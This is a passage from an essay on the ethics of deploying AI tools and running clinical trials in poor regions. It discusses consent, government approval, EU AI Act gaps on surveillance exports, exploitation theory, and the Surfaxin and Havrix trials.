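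Users can consent to an AI system even if its developer never measured its error rate, just as people join trials of drugs whose effects nobody knows yet. The developer can admit that it never measured the error rate, and it should tell users that they are agreeing to an experiment.

### When there is no other choice

Someone might object that a parent with no nurse to call did not really choose the chatbot, even after reading an excellent notice.

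Having no alternative does not by itself make a choice involuntary. A patient with a burst appendix must choose between surgery and probable death, and surgeons rightly treat that patient's consent as valid. If desperation invalidated consent, doctors could not treat their sickest patients. Poverty similarly narrows people's options, and an approver who disregards a parent's decision because the parent is poor takes away one of the family's few choices.

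Whether using an AI system counts as consent depends partly on who removed the alternatives. If a health ministry closes its nurses' telephone line and then offers the callers a chatbot, those who use it have agreed only that it is better than nothing. The ministry took away a service they had, and perhaps one they were entitled to, so it cannot cite their use of the chatbot as approval of the exchange. The same applies to a clinic that sends patients to the back of the queue if they won't let an AI system read their X-rays. High usage figures are therefore poor evidence of consent, since they may only reflect the loss of the old service.

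The opposite worry is paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Rich countries keep untested medicines from their own citizens, and few people find this insulting, because hardly anyone can check a medicine for themselves. An approver who keeps an untested chatbot from Hausa speakers for the same reason is treating them the way rich countries treat their own citizens. But the refusal may do them more harm. A patient in Paris who cannot get one product can usually get another, whereas a parent in a district without a nurse may have to guess what to do. An informed choice should therefore count for more where people have fewer options, provided that the risk is their own.

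If the parent's choice is fully valid, nobody has exposed them to a risk without permission, but they can still object that the developer could have supplied a much better system for a few cents more. Similarly, a landlord ought to fix a damp flat even if the tenant knowingly rented it because it was the only one they could afford. Whether a deal can wrong somebody who gains from it and agrees to it is a further question.

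The AI Act intervenes only in narrow cases, banning AI systems that exploit a person's "specific social or economic situation" to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban might well cover a chatbot that pressed poor parents into buying a useless remedy instead of going to hospital, but it would not cover one that merely gave mediocre advice to people with no better source.

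### What clinicians can agree to

In a clinic, clinicians use the AI system, but patients bear most of the risk. Clinicians also have a stake in how the system affects their workload and their liability for mistakes. In the randomised trial, officers gave written consent and could ignore the tool's advice, but they remained fully responsible for their patients, even if they followed a bad suggestion.

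Agweyu and colleagues excluded from their analysis 570 visits, about 5% of those enrolled, in which the patient had agreed to take part but the officer had not. Neither person's agreement counts as consent from the other.

The 2025 rollout gave clinicians less say. Penda assigned the tool at random and ranked the clinicians who got it by how often they left red warnings unresolved. The written consent that Korom and colleagues describe was for an anonymous survey. Employers often introduce software this way, and the pressure seems to have worked, since clinicians resolved far more warnings afterwards. But it would work just as well with a worse model, because clinicians who know that managers are counting ignored warnings have a reason to follow doubtful advice. High compliance under such a scheme therefore does not show that clinicians have judged the tool safe.

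### People who never agreed

The right to take risks with one's own health does not fully apply to a chatbot for parents, because the patient is the child. Parents decide for small children because somebody has to and parents usually want what is best for them, but they have less freedom to take risks for a child than for themselves. An adult may refuse a blood transfusion, but in many countries a court can order one for that adult's child. An approver should therefore give more weight to evidence about what happens to the children than to parents' willingness to take a chance.

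It helps to divide *h*, the harm in the release rule, into harm to users and harm to everyone else, including people who may have no connection with the user. Valid consent from users is a reason to tolerate more harm to them, but not to anyone else.

Suppose a Hausa chatbot has a filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests but also 30% of harmless ones, because it understands Hausa poorly. If the chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a month, 100 of them harmful, removing the filter would let it answer 29,970 more harmless requests and 90 more harmful ones. Ordinary users would benefit, and the developer may be tempted to cite this as a reason to remove the filter, but other people would bear the risk. One of the 90 harmful requests may come from a man trying to find the wife who fled from him, or from someone planning to poison a relative.

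The developer's third option is to pay for a filter that understands Hausa. Ordinary users would then get their answers, and potential victims would keep most of their protection. The apparent conflict between the two groups comes largely from the developer's unwillingness to spend the money.

The victims may also live in another country. Anyone with translation software can send a request in Hausa, so people anywhere can exploit a gap in one language. Faruna's small test of Nigerian languages suggests that such gaps exist. A Nigerian minister could not accept this risk on behalf of somebody in Brazil.

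The risk to others need not be zero. Societies accept some pedestrian deaths from cars and some antibiotic resistance, but they limit these risks with rules that apply to every driver and prescriber. An approver can ask whether the same risk to bystanders would be acceptable if the users were rich. If not, the users' poverty does not make it acceptable, unless they benefit so much more that the same rule would permit the risk for anyone who benefited as much.

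A patient may give up their own privacy in return for advice, but not a relative's. A pregnant woman's HIV test, for example, also reveals something about her partner and child. At Penda, software removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed any notes, which protected relatives who had not signed a consent form.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A company that offers an app for making such images must have a reliable way to collect consent from the person depicted, and the user's agreement does not replace that consent.

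### Letting a government decide

Individuals cannot opt out of some AI systems. Residents cannot avoid a camera on their street, and a patient at a clinic with one nurse cannot avoid the tools the nurse uses. Someone then has to accept or refuse the system for the whole group, and the government is the obvious candidate.

There is a good case for letting each country set its own threshold. A health ministry should know how many children are dying, how few nurses it has and what else the money could buy. Unlike a foreign regulator, it answers, at least in principle, to the people who will gain or lose. RotaShield shows the risk of leaving the decision to another country. Withdrawing the vaccine was sensible for American children but left poorer countries without it.

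A country may also have its own view of how much risk is worth taking. In the release rule, no calculation determines *t*, the required margin of benefit over harm, or *s*, the required strength of evidence. If Kenya chose a lower *s* than France and applied it to all Kenyans, its rule would differ from France's, but it would not be applying a double standard. The developer would still have to justify selling a weak product, even with Kenya's permission.

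This argument holds only if the government has made a decision. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, determined that AI Consult fell outside its scope. That is not necessarily a sign of weak regulation, since American law also exempts some decision-support software whose reasoning clinicians can check. But a regulator that does not oversee a product has not accepted a lower threshold for it. The trial needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission because it was research. A clinic that simply bought a similar tool might not need research approval from any of them.

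A government may also lack the staff to judge an AI system and rely instead on American or European approval. It has then not set its own safety threshold, and the approval is weak evidence of how safe the system is for its own patients. Zhou and Gattinger warn that an algorithm may then recommend treatments that are unsuitable or too expensive for a poorer setting.

Funding can make it difficult to refuse an AI system. The Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial at Penda, and OpenAI paid for the earlier study and gave Penda computing credits. This does not show that the money influenced any approval. Kenyan researchers helped to design and lead the trial, Kenyan physicians judged its outcomes, and the foundation had no part in the design or analysis. The risk is greater where a donor covers much of a ministry's budget and also favours a particular AI system. The ministry may then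 face a choice like the one Lurie suspected local scientists had faced in the 1990s, between a placebo trial and no trial. A useful check is whether the ministry could refuse the AI system and keep the rest of the money.

The hardest problem is representation. The officials who approve a chatbot for a distant district may use private hospitals themselves, and speakers of a minority language may have little influence in the capital. Local committees do not always solve the problem, as the poorly attended vote on the Ivorian zidovudine trial showed. A better sign of consent is that the people affected can object before the release and officials have to respond.

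Whether a government is elected matters more for some systems than for others. An unelected government can reasonably accept a vaccine that saves children's lives, because the children who run the risk also get the benefit, and outsiders can check the results. Its consent counts for much less when the government gains from the system and other people bear the harm.

### Banned in Europe, sold abroad

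Surveillance technology is the clearest case. The AI Act bans several uses of AI in the EU, including some forms of social scoring, in which a system rates people on their behaviour or character, leading to unjustified treatment. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school.

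The EU AI Act's bans apply to companies that place a prohibited system on the market, put it into service or use it. But the Act defines the first two as supplying the system in the EU, and it exempts development work done before a system goes on the market. So a European company can apparently build a social scoring system at home and sell it only abroad. After the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, a coalition of digital rights and migrants' groups also read it as allowing such exports, in *A dangerous precedent*, from the European digital rights network EDRi. If the company also ran the system from Europe for a foreign client, the Act might apply, since it covers organisations in the EU that use AI.

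Amnesty International had objected during the negotiations. Its *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* cites French, Swedish and Dutch companies whose surveillance systems China has used in programmes against Uyghurs, and a Dutch company's cameras that Israeli police have used in occupied East Jerusalem. When the negotiators reached a deal without an export ban, Amnesty said that letting companies profit abroad from technology the EU considers impermissible at home set "a dangerous double standard".

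Amnesty's charge of a double standard is clearer for social scoring than for live facial recognition, because the Act restricts only law enforcement's use of live facial recognition in public places, not its sale, and allows exceptions such as searches for missing people. China is also not a low-resource setting, so the double standard is between people inside and outside the EU rather than between rich and poor. Poor countries do buy surveillance tools from Europe, though. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) cites its 2014 finding that Ethiopia's government had used spyware from European companies against journalists and opposition members living abroad. This was ordinary spyware rather than AI, but here too a government bought a tool to use on other people.

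The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, left this gap open. It kept the definitions that tie the bans to the EU market, so its new ban on intimate images has the same limit. The original bans have all applied since February 2025. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI, meaning systems that the Act permits but subjects to checks. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

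The EU attributes the delay in applying the AI Act's high-risk checks to late technical standards and says it did not intend to reduce protection. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the delay a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". Because of the delay, a developer who skips these checks in Ghana this year is not giving Ghanaians less protection than the Act currently requires for Europeans, though European medical device law already applies separately.

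Defenders of exports can appeal to sovereignty, since the EU has no authority to decide how police in another country should work, and former colonies of its member states have particular reason to resent instruction. They can also argue that needs differ, and that a government facing frequent kidnappings or bombings might reasonably accept more surveillance than Denmark would. The AI Act itself recognises such needs by letting European police use live facial recognition to search for abduction victims or to prevent a terrorist attack.

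These replies are strong for vaccines and clinical tools, and they are the reason to reject a general ban on exporting whatever is illegal at home. Such a ban could keep a product like RotaShield from the children who need it most. Amnesty International's *Toxic double standards* supports a ban, as do Greenpeace and more than 100 other organisations.

Arguments from consent are weak for surveillance tools, because the buyer is not the person harmed. The customers are police forces and intelligence services, and the targets in the cases that Human Rights Watch describes are journalists, activists and other critics. A government that accepts the risk is like a user who wants an intimate image of somebody else, since neither can consent for the person harmed. A company that declines the sale is not being paternalistic towards dissidents, who never asked for the system. A state's sovereign right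 to make its own policing rules also does not oblige European companies to sell it equipment.

The argument from need also omits the safeguards in the European rule. Before police in the EU may use live facial recognition, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first, but they must request permission within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. An exporter who sells the cameras to a country without independent courts sells the capability without those limits. A citizen of that country is likely to suffer more from the same system than a Dane would, so the difference between the countries is a reason for a stricter rule.

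A more practical objection is that buyers Europe turns away may go elsewhere. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is Israeli, and Chinese companies sell cameras all over the world. An export ban may therefore protect fewer people than its supporters hope. It could still raise the price or delay the purchase, and the existence of other suppliers is a weak excuse for supplying a harmful tool.

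The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which is separate from the AI Act, requires companies to get a licence before they export certain surveillance technology, including biometric surveillance, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Governments must consider the buyer's human rights record before they grant a licence, but they can still grant one if that record is poor. A tool for reading pupils' emotions, which the AI Act bans in European schools, might not count as surveillance technology under the regulation.

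Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for their licensing records and found sales from Poland to Rwanda and from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan. Between 2018 and 2023, a period that partly predates the new rules, Bulgaria licensed exports to countries likely to use them for repression, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Licensing records cannot show what the buyers did with the equipment. Many governments also withheld details, citing trade secrets or national security, and 2024 European Commission guidelines let them publish very little. People whom these systems may target therefore often cannot find out about a sale or object to it.

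## When a beneficial deployment still exploits people

A developer that could easily offer a better chatbot may wrong users by giving them a weak one, even if they benefit from it and knowingly accept it.

In an NIH lecture, *Exploitation in Clinical Research*, Wertheimer (2014) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of somebody. Slavery does this by force and leaves its victims worse off, but Wertheimer is more interested in deals that both sides accept and gain from. In one example, a driver is stuck in a snowbank on a country road at night, and a passer-by who could pull the car out in two minutes asks for $200. The driver would rather pay than stay there, but the price still seems unfair.

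Suppose users' fair share of the benefits from an AI system is 10 units, but the developer offers them 3, and they get 0 without a deal. The offer leaves them 3 units better off than no deal but 7 units worse off than a fair one. This is mutually beneficial exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of people in a deal they agree to and gain from.

### How to tell that an offer is unfair

It is hard to establish that the fair share is 10, even leaving aside what the share should consist of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives a counterexample to splitting the gains equally. A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, they get 99.9% of the joint gain, so by the equal-split test the hiker is exploiting the seller.

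Doctors and plumbers profit from people's vulnerability every day, so that cannot be the test either. Wertheimer's own standard was the price something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side is badly informed or under undue pressure. For an AI release, the equivalent is what users would get if several developers had to compete for them. If a missing safeguard costs little compared with what the release earns, one of those developers would presumably add it to win users, so an offer without it is unfair.

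The market test has gaps. Pressure does not always make a price unfair, since it can be fair to charge someone who forgot their lunch a bit more for a sandwich. A competitive price can also be very low where everyone is poor, so terms that many people would call exploitative may pass the test.

### Can an offer be worse than nothing?

Most people think that a developer with no ties to a poor region may stay away from it. This makes the charge of exploitation puzzling, because a developer who offers 3 has done more for the region than one who offers nothing. Wertheimer called the resulting argument the non-worseness claim but did not accept it, according to Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*. For the example above, it goes like this:

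1. The developer may offer users nothing.
2. An offer of 3 leaves users better off than no offer, they accept it, and it hurts nobody else.
3. A deal that benefits the people affected, and that they accept, cannot be morally worse than no deal.
4. So offering 3 is not morally worse than offering nothing.
5. Since offering nothing is allowed, offering 3 cannot be seriously wrong.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who defends sweatshops on similar grounds, adds that it seems unfair to impose new duties on someone because they have already done more than morality required. Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell also argue that the people owed such a duty can waive it if they would rather have the deal without it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further and argues that many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong if the consent is valid.

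Faraci replies that "morally worse" can describe either an outcome or an act. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five produces a better outcome than one who lets the five die, yet most people think the killing is wrong. Similarly, a world in which users get 3 may be better than one in which they get nothing, even though the developer acts wrongly by offering 3 and would not act wrongly by staying away.

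The argument also leaves out the option of offering 10. Suppose two people are stuck in a burning building, and going in is so dangerous that nobody has to do it. A passer-by goes in anyway and could bring both out at no extra risk. It would be wrong to leave one behind, even though the danger would have excused staying outside. Similarly, a developer may stay out of a region because entering it is expensive, but once it has entered, that expense doesn't excuse leaving out a safeguard that would cost almost nothing to add. The reasoning is much weaker if going from 3 to 10 would cost the developer a lot.

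A regulator may have fewer options than the developer, who can offer 0, 3 or 10. If the regulator can only permit or forbid the deal, it may have to choose between 3 and 0. Faraci therefore defends what he calls the "Reasonable View", that a deal can be wrongfully exploitative even though outsiders should not try to stop it. Wertheimer likewise separated the duties of researchers, who should not exploit anyone, from those of ethics committees, which have to ask whether interfering would help.

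### The Surfaxin proposal

Discovery Laboratories' plan to test Surfaxin on newborns in Latin America is a real example. The fullest early account is Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug*, which draws on internal FDA papers. Lurie, Wolfe and a paediatrician sent it to the US health secretary in February 2001.

Surfaxin is a surfactant, a liquid that doctors put into the lungs of premature babies so that the air sacs can open. The FDA had already approved four surfactants, the first in 1990. Surfaxin's maker planned a trial in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico. Some hospitals there used surfactants, but the company chose hospitals that had none and planned to give 325 babies a placebo. In a separate European trial, every baby would get either Surfaxin or a surfactant already on sale.

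The FDA papers acknowledged that such a placebo trial was "considered unethical in the USA". FDA staff discussed the plan at a meeting about placebo groups in trials for deadly diseases, and the meeting's title ended with "is the developing world the answer?" According to CBS News, the FDA had encouraged the plan.

Public Citizen estimated that 17 babies in the placebo group would die for lack of a surfactant. It assumed that 30% of the babies would die within 28 days, half of them from respiratory distress, and that a surfactant would prevent 34% of those deaths. The estimate is probably too low. The 34% came from trials that counted newborn deaths from all causes, so it applies to all the expected deaths, not just half. The figure was also a reduction in the odds of death, which is larger than the percentage reduction in deaths. Correcting for both gives about 26 deaths.

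The letter's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the babies stood to gain. Suppose the trial had two groups of 325 and Surfaxin worked as well as the older drugs.

| Option | Deaths prevented among 650 babies |
|---|---|
| No trial | 0 |
| Placebo trial | 17 |
| Trial in which every baby gets a surfactant | 33 |

The placebo trial was better for these babies than no trial, but much worse than another trial the company could have run. The equipment and training the company promised would have added to the benefit of either trial.

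Giving the 325 control babies an existing drug would have cost about $350,000 to $790,000 at American wholesale prices. The company later said it expected Surfaxin to earn $150 million to $200 million a year from its use in newborns, according to BioWorld. Showing that Surfaxin was better than an effective drug would also have taken more babies, and probably more time, than showing that it was better than a placebo. Public Citizen replied that speed mattered mainly to the company, because four surfactants were already on sale. The hospitals' lack of equipment did not justify withholding the drug either, because babies in the trial would already have the breathing tubes through which doctors give surfactants.

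After the criticism, the company's chief executive, Robert Capetola, said that the trial would include a third group given an existing surfactant. He also said that if Surfaxin worked, the company would supply it at a very low price for ten years in the countries that hosted the trial. Public Citizen still objected because some babies would get a placebo. On 4 April 2001, Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* announced that the company had dropped the placebo group.

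When the company announced the new trial, it expected to enrol about 1,500 babies, most likely from North America, South America and Europe, as Huggett reported. So the poorest hospitals may have lost their trial without the company leaving Latin America. The usual account, which Wenner (2014) gives in *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* despite favouring stricter rules, is that the company took its trial to rich countries and the poor hospitals got nothing. The FDA still eventually approved the company's drug, Surfaxin, according to *Approaches to Dose Finding in Neonates*.

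### Complicity in injustice

Erik Malmqvist argues in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect* that exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them if the exploiter takes advantage of unjust conditions, because the exploiter then becomes complicit in the injustice, while a company that stays away does not. One consequence, according to *Trading participation for access to health-care* (Camporesi and Mameli, 2016), is that rich countries benefit from cheap trials abroad and so have less reason to change the conditions that make them cheap.

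This reply works for Surfaxin only if the hospitals lacked surfactants because of injustice and not just bad luck, and if a company can be complicit in an injustice it did nothing to cause. Wertheimer's example of an unemployed lawyer counts against the second condition. The lawyer has been unjustly fired from a job that paid $150,000, and a community college offers the lawyer a teaching post at $30,000. The college benefits from the injustice, but it would be strange to accuse it of exploitation.

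Malmqvist could answer that the college pays the lawyer what it pays any teacher, while Discovery Laboratories offered Latin American babies less than it offered European ones. I think this answers the example well, but it makes complicity depend on unfair terms, so it looks less like a separate wrong. I also doubt that a single trial or chatbot gives a rich country much reason to keep another country poor, though a whole industry might.

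### A duty to help

The non-worseness claim fails if the developer was never free to offer nothing. Most people accept some duty to help those in serious need but usually think the helper may choose whom to help. The philosopher Jeremy Snyder argues that dealing with particular people can narrow this choice. If a company's doctors are treating a baby who needs a surfactant, the company cannot justify withholding the drug by saying that it gives to charity elsewhere.

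Snyder has to assume that dealing with poor hospitals creates a new duty for the company. Zwolinski denies this, and the assumption has the awkward consequence that a company can escape the duty by never dealing with them. If the duty exists before any contact, a company can't escape it that way, but then staying away is also wrong, and may be worse, since it leaves the babies with nothing. Anyone who criticises Discovery Laboratories for breaching this prior duty should also criticise the companies that never offered these hospitals anything.

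It is also unclear how much a company would owe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Snyder and Ruth Sample's view that a fair deal has to meet the other side's basic needs, and gives the example of someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder. The buyer surely does not have to pay enough to support the stallholder for a year. Similarly, a developer whose AI answers one question about a child's fever does not owe the family a clinic, though the developer may well owe them an answer that someone has checked.

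### Better terms through common rules

Wenner criticizes what Wertheimer called the Permitted Exploitation Principle, without taking a position on whether any particular deal is wrong. Under this principle, outsiders should not interfere with an unfair deal if the weaker side benefits and makes an informed, voluntary choice, and nobody else is harmed. Wenner objects that judging deals one at a time misses what a general rule could achieve.

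Suppose a developer could release in any of several similar regions, and the release is worth 15 units to it before it gives users anything. If one region demands 10 and the others accept 3, the developer goes to one of the others and keeps 12 instead of 5. So no region can safely ask for more than 3. If every region has to demand 10, the developer still gains 5 by releasing, and its users get 10. A minimum wage protects workers from undercutting each other in much the same way. Wenner does not consider such a rule paternalistic, because it gets people more of what they already want.

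American and European regulators could enforce the rule by refusing to consider evidence from trials that gave the host community too little. Drug companies make most of their money in those markets, so few could ignore the rule.

The usual reply is that strict rules drive developers away and leave people with nothing. Wertheimer gives the example of infants on planes, who are safer in their own seats with a restraint. Requiring this could cause more deaths, because some parents would drive instead of buying another ticket. Wertheimer suggests that a minimum wage is acceptable if employers are more likely to pay it than to stop hiring.

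That is only a rough guide, because the right threshold depends on how much people could gain or lose. Demanding 10 units of benefit is better for users on average than accepting 3 if the developer is more than 30% likely to agree. A smaller demand may be better still. If the developer is 40% likely to agree to 10 units and 90% likely to agree to 6, users can expect 4 units on average from the larger demand and 5.4 from the smaller one.

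To show that sponsors would stay, Wenner cites a 2001 estimate that a full set of trials for a tuberculosis treatment would cost $26.6 million in a rich country and $9.9 million in a poorer one. A sponsor could spend up to $16.7 million more on participants and their communities before the poorer country lost its price advantage. But this is an old estimate for one disease, and a sponsor might move to a country the rule did not cover. Wenner also accepts that charities and public agencies have limited budgets and might run fewer trials.

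It is hard to say how much an AI developer saves by collecting its evidence in a poor country. A rule enforced through rich markets would also not constrain a developer that wanted to sell only in poor ones.

### Unjust background conditions

Wertheimer's account is transactional, meaning it is about how a single deal divides the gains. Structural accounts are about why one side had so little to bargain with. Following Snyder, Ross (2015) calls these concerns micro fairness and macro fairness in *Addressing Potential Exploitation in Clinical Research on Human Subjects*.

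The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, without which the exploiter would have gained less and the other side more. An employer who benefits from paying workers $2 an hour exploits them if the wage is that low because somebody unjustly deprived them of other jobs, but not if it is that low because their skills are not worth more to anyone, even if they cannot live on it. The economist John Roemer compares whole groups instead. Roughly, a group is exploited if the rest of society dominates it and if, were the group to leave with a fair share of the assets, it would be better off and the rest would be worse off.

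The two approaches give different reasons for condemning the Surfaxin trial. On the transactional view, the trial was wrong because the company could have treated the control babies and kept most of its expected gain. On a structural view, it was wrong because the company could propose a placebo group only where hospitals lacked a drug that other hospitals in the same countries had. If the hospitals without the drug had received their fair share, few parents would have agreed to a 50% chance that their baby would get no drug. The structural objection would hold even if an existing surfactant had been too expensive for the company to provide. Camporesi and Mameli think Wertheimer's account is too lenient on drug companies because it leaves out such background conditions.

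But a structural account depends on a view about which shortages are unjust, and people who agree about the facts of a case may disagree about that. It also gives a developer less guidance, because a firm that can pay a nurse to check its chatbot's answers still cannot undo decades of bad government. An approver will probably find the structural account more useful for deciding who else should contribute than for deciding whether to allow a release.

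### An untested health assistant

Suppose a firm wants to sell a health assistant in a rich country, where the regulator requires evidence from real use. To get that evidence, the firm first releases the assistant free in a poor region, tells users that nobody has tested it, and records what happens. Each year the assistant helps an additional 30 seriously ill people get care. If a nurse reviewed the doubtful cases, it would help 100 more people get care, but the firm does not pay for one. The review would cost $200,000, and the firm expects approval in the rich country to bring in $20 million in profit. The region is short of nurses partly because of past injustice.

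The table changes one of these facts at a time. Its last column applies when the local regulator can only allow or block the release, and the firm would leave if blocked.

| What changes | Does the firm take unfair advantage? | Does it profit from injustice? | Should the local regulator block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody outside the region gains | No | No | No |
| The review costs $25 million | Probably not | Yes | No |
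| The firm already owes the region a review | Yes | Yes | No |
| The assistant keeps 20 people a year from care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A larger profit does not make the deal fairer. In Malmqvist's *(Mis)Understanding Exploitation*, an industrialist buys better machines and earns much more, while a badly paid worker's hours, wages and dangers stay the same. The worker is no less exploited as a result, even if the industrialist gives the profit to charity. Likewise, the benefit of a tested product to patients in the rich country does not excuse the firm's terms. If nobody outside the region gains, there is no exploitation, because exploitation requires someone who benefits. A charity that ran the same weak assistant purely for local people would therefore not be exploiting them, though it might be doing too little for them.

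A $25 million review would cost more than the release earns. No competing developer could afford to offer it either, so Wertheimer's market test would probably allow the deal. The burning building argument against the deal also fails, because the extra help is no longer cheap. The deal is still objectionable on a structural account, because the region would not need the firm's nurse if it already had its fair share of nurses. The verdict on the firm therefore depends on its financial records, which it may not want to show anyone.

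If the health ministry has already paid for a reviewed service, the firm is not free to offer nothing, so the non-worseness claim does not apply. The users are owed 100 units of benefit and have lost 70 of them. The regulator should try to enforce the contract, but if it can't, letting the assistant run is still better for patients than blocking it.

If the assistant keeps people from care, the claim that users gain is false, and the local regulator can refuse the release without relying on a theory of exploitation. No other change in the table gives that regulator a reason to block. The rich country's regulator has more power because it could refuse evidence from any release that lacked a review, and a firm that expected to make $20 million would almost certainly pay $200,000 to meet that requirement. So the rich country's regulator may be best able to improve the terms for people in the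 poor region, though its own citizens stand to benefit from the evidence.

The local regulator also cannot know beforehand whether the assistant will bring 30 more people to care or keep 20 away. Discovery Laboratories could at least cite 35 trials of similar drugs, completed by 1993, that together showed surfactants save newborns. A firm with an untested assistant has no comparable evidence, so it cannot yet claim that its users are better off with the deal than without it.

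## What developers owe in return

A developer that wants to be fair to people in a poor region still has to decide what to give them. It could promise them the finished product, pay for something they want more, or strengthen the clinics they depend on. Research ethicists have argued for each of these options, and a vaccine trial in Thailand shows how much the choice matters.

### A vaccine for soldiers and travellers

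Havrix protects against hepatitis A, a liver infection that spreads through contaminated food and water. *Protection against hepatitis A by an inactivated vaccine* (1994) reports a trial that began in January 1991 and enrolled 40,119 children at 148 Thai primary schools. Some received Havrix and the rest a hepatitis B vaccine. Eighteen months later, the researchers offered each child the other vaccine. Of the 40 children who fell ill with hepatitis A during the comparison, 38 had not yet received Havrix, which put its efficacy at about 95%.

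The 38 cases occurred among roughly 19,000 children, so giving Havrix to 1,000 children prevented about two illnesses in just over a year. Most of those illnesses were probably mild. Where hepatitis A is common, most people catch it when they are young, usually without symptoms, and are then immune. Adults who catch it are much more likely than children to become seriously ill.

Much of the benefit therefore went to people from countries where the disease is rare. NIH Office of Technology Transfer's *Havrix® Waging War Against a Common Enemy* (2002) names soldiers and travellers from such countries, and American communities that used the vaccine against outbreaks. The US Army ran the Thai trial under an agreement with the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham. Until then, soldiers had relied on antibody injections, which the US military's infectious disease research programme, MIDRP, described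 as "impractical and unpopular" in large, long deployments. By 1999, doctors around the world had given more than 65 million doses of Havrix and a similar vaccine.

The Thai children in the trial got two free vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine was probably worth more to them, since that virus can cause liver cancer decades later.

### Access to the product

The first answer is that a community that helps test a product should be able to get it afterwards. Under the 1993 CIOMS guidelines, sponsors should agree in advance to make any successful product "reasonably available" in the host community or country. The 2016 version requires sponsors and researchers to "make every effort" to provide both the product and the knowledge gained. Public Citizen showed that such promises are practical by citing four agreements that sponsors had carried out.

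The Declaration of Helsinki protects a smaller group, the trial's participants. Under the 2024 text, before a trial starts, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants who still need the treatment afterwards to get it, if the trial has found it beneficial and reasonably safe. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and researchers must explain the arrangements when they ask for consent. The Havrix trial would broadly have met this rule because it offered the vaccine to both trial groups, but the rule would not have required anyone to provide it to other Thai children.

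A promise of reasonable availability would have covered those children too, but most of them would hardly have noticed the illness that the vaccine prevents. A vaccine can also be available without being affordable. The NIH had invented part of Havrix, and it then required "reasonable pricing" for inventions it licensed exclusively. SmithKline was exempt because its licence was not exclusive, according to Antiviral Agents Bulletin's *FDA Approves Hepatitis A Virus Vaccine* (1995).

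The main objection is that this standard specifies the kind of benefit but ignores the amount. *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries*, by El Setouhy, Agbenyega and colleagues, argues that it is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It can be too lenient because many trials never produce anything to make available, either because they are early safety studies or because they find that the treatment does not work. The participants take the risks, and their community gets at most the news that the treatment failed. The same would happen to a district that hosted the pilot of an unsuccessful chatbot.

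### A package of the community's choosing

At a workshop in Malawi in March 2001, the bioethicist Reidar Lie argued that ethics committees should not insist on access to the product, because research can help a country in other ways. The fair benefits approach, which grew out of that talk, holds that a host community should receive a fair share of what a project yields, in whatever form the community prefers.

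Under the fair benefits approach, as Wendler and Shah (2017) describe it in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, a project must still address a local health need. The community's share of the benefits should rise with the risks its members take and with how much outsiders gain from their contribution. Local people help decide which benefits they receive, and a body such as the WHO could keep a public record of past deals for them to compare with an offer.

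For Havrix, this would mean adding up everything Thailand received, including the hepatitis B vaccine and any improvement in local health services, and comparing it with what the army and SmithKline gained. *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (Lie, 2010) argues that the trial could still have been justified even though the vaccine was of little use to Thais, but only if the trial was the most prudent way to build up the services Thailand needed.

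Wendler and Shah see no reason why the benefits package should consist of health care. Nobody thinks a sneaker factory has to pay its workers in sneakers. Similarly, a village that helps test a chatbot might rather have a well than free use of the chatbot.

But poor communities are in a weak position to bargain, since a sponsor can often choose the place that demands least. *Access and use of human tissues from the developing world* mentions a deal in which people gave DNA in exchange for toothbrushes. London objects that if any offer a community accepts counts as fair, unequal power determines what people are entitled to.

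Wendler and Shah reply that acceptance does not make an offer fair. A jury decides whether a defendant is guilty, but it can be wrong, and a desperate community can misjudge an offer in the same way. This is a good answer to London's charge, but it does not explain what does make an offer fair. They admit that the approach has no principle for deciding this, and no settled procedure for a community that insists on accepting too little. Past deals may not help much either, because if weak bargainers made most of them, a poor offer will look normal by comparison.

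Lie has since rejected the approach for a different reason, arguing that a fair split between the parties can still waste scarce research money. Suppose one project gives its hosts a generous package but produces knowledge that few patients need, while another would prevent many deaths from malaria at the same cost. If we compare only how the projects divide their gains, we have no reason to prefer the malaria project. Wendler and Shah answer that a country can ask its ethics committees to also check that resources are put to their best use. That would work, but the committees would then make some of the most important decisions before anyone discussed the package.

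### Strengthening local institutions

London's human development approach starts from what a community's institutions owe their members. It permits a foreign research project only if the project helps those institutions meet important health needs that existing knowledge and resources cannot meet. The weaker the local health system, the more the sponsor has to do to turn the results into lasting care, usually with partners such as aid agencies. A sponsor that cannot find partners should look for a community with the same health problem and a better-equipped health system.

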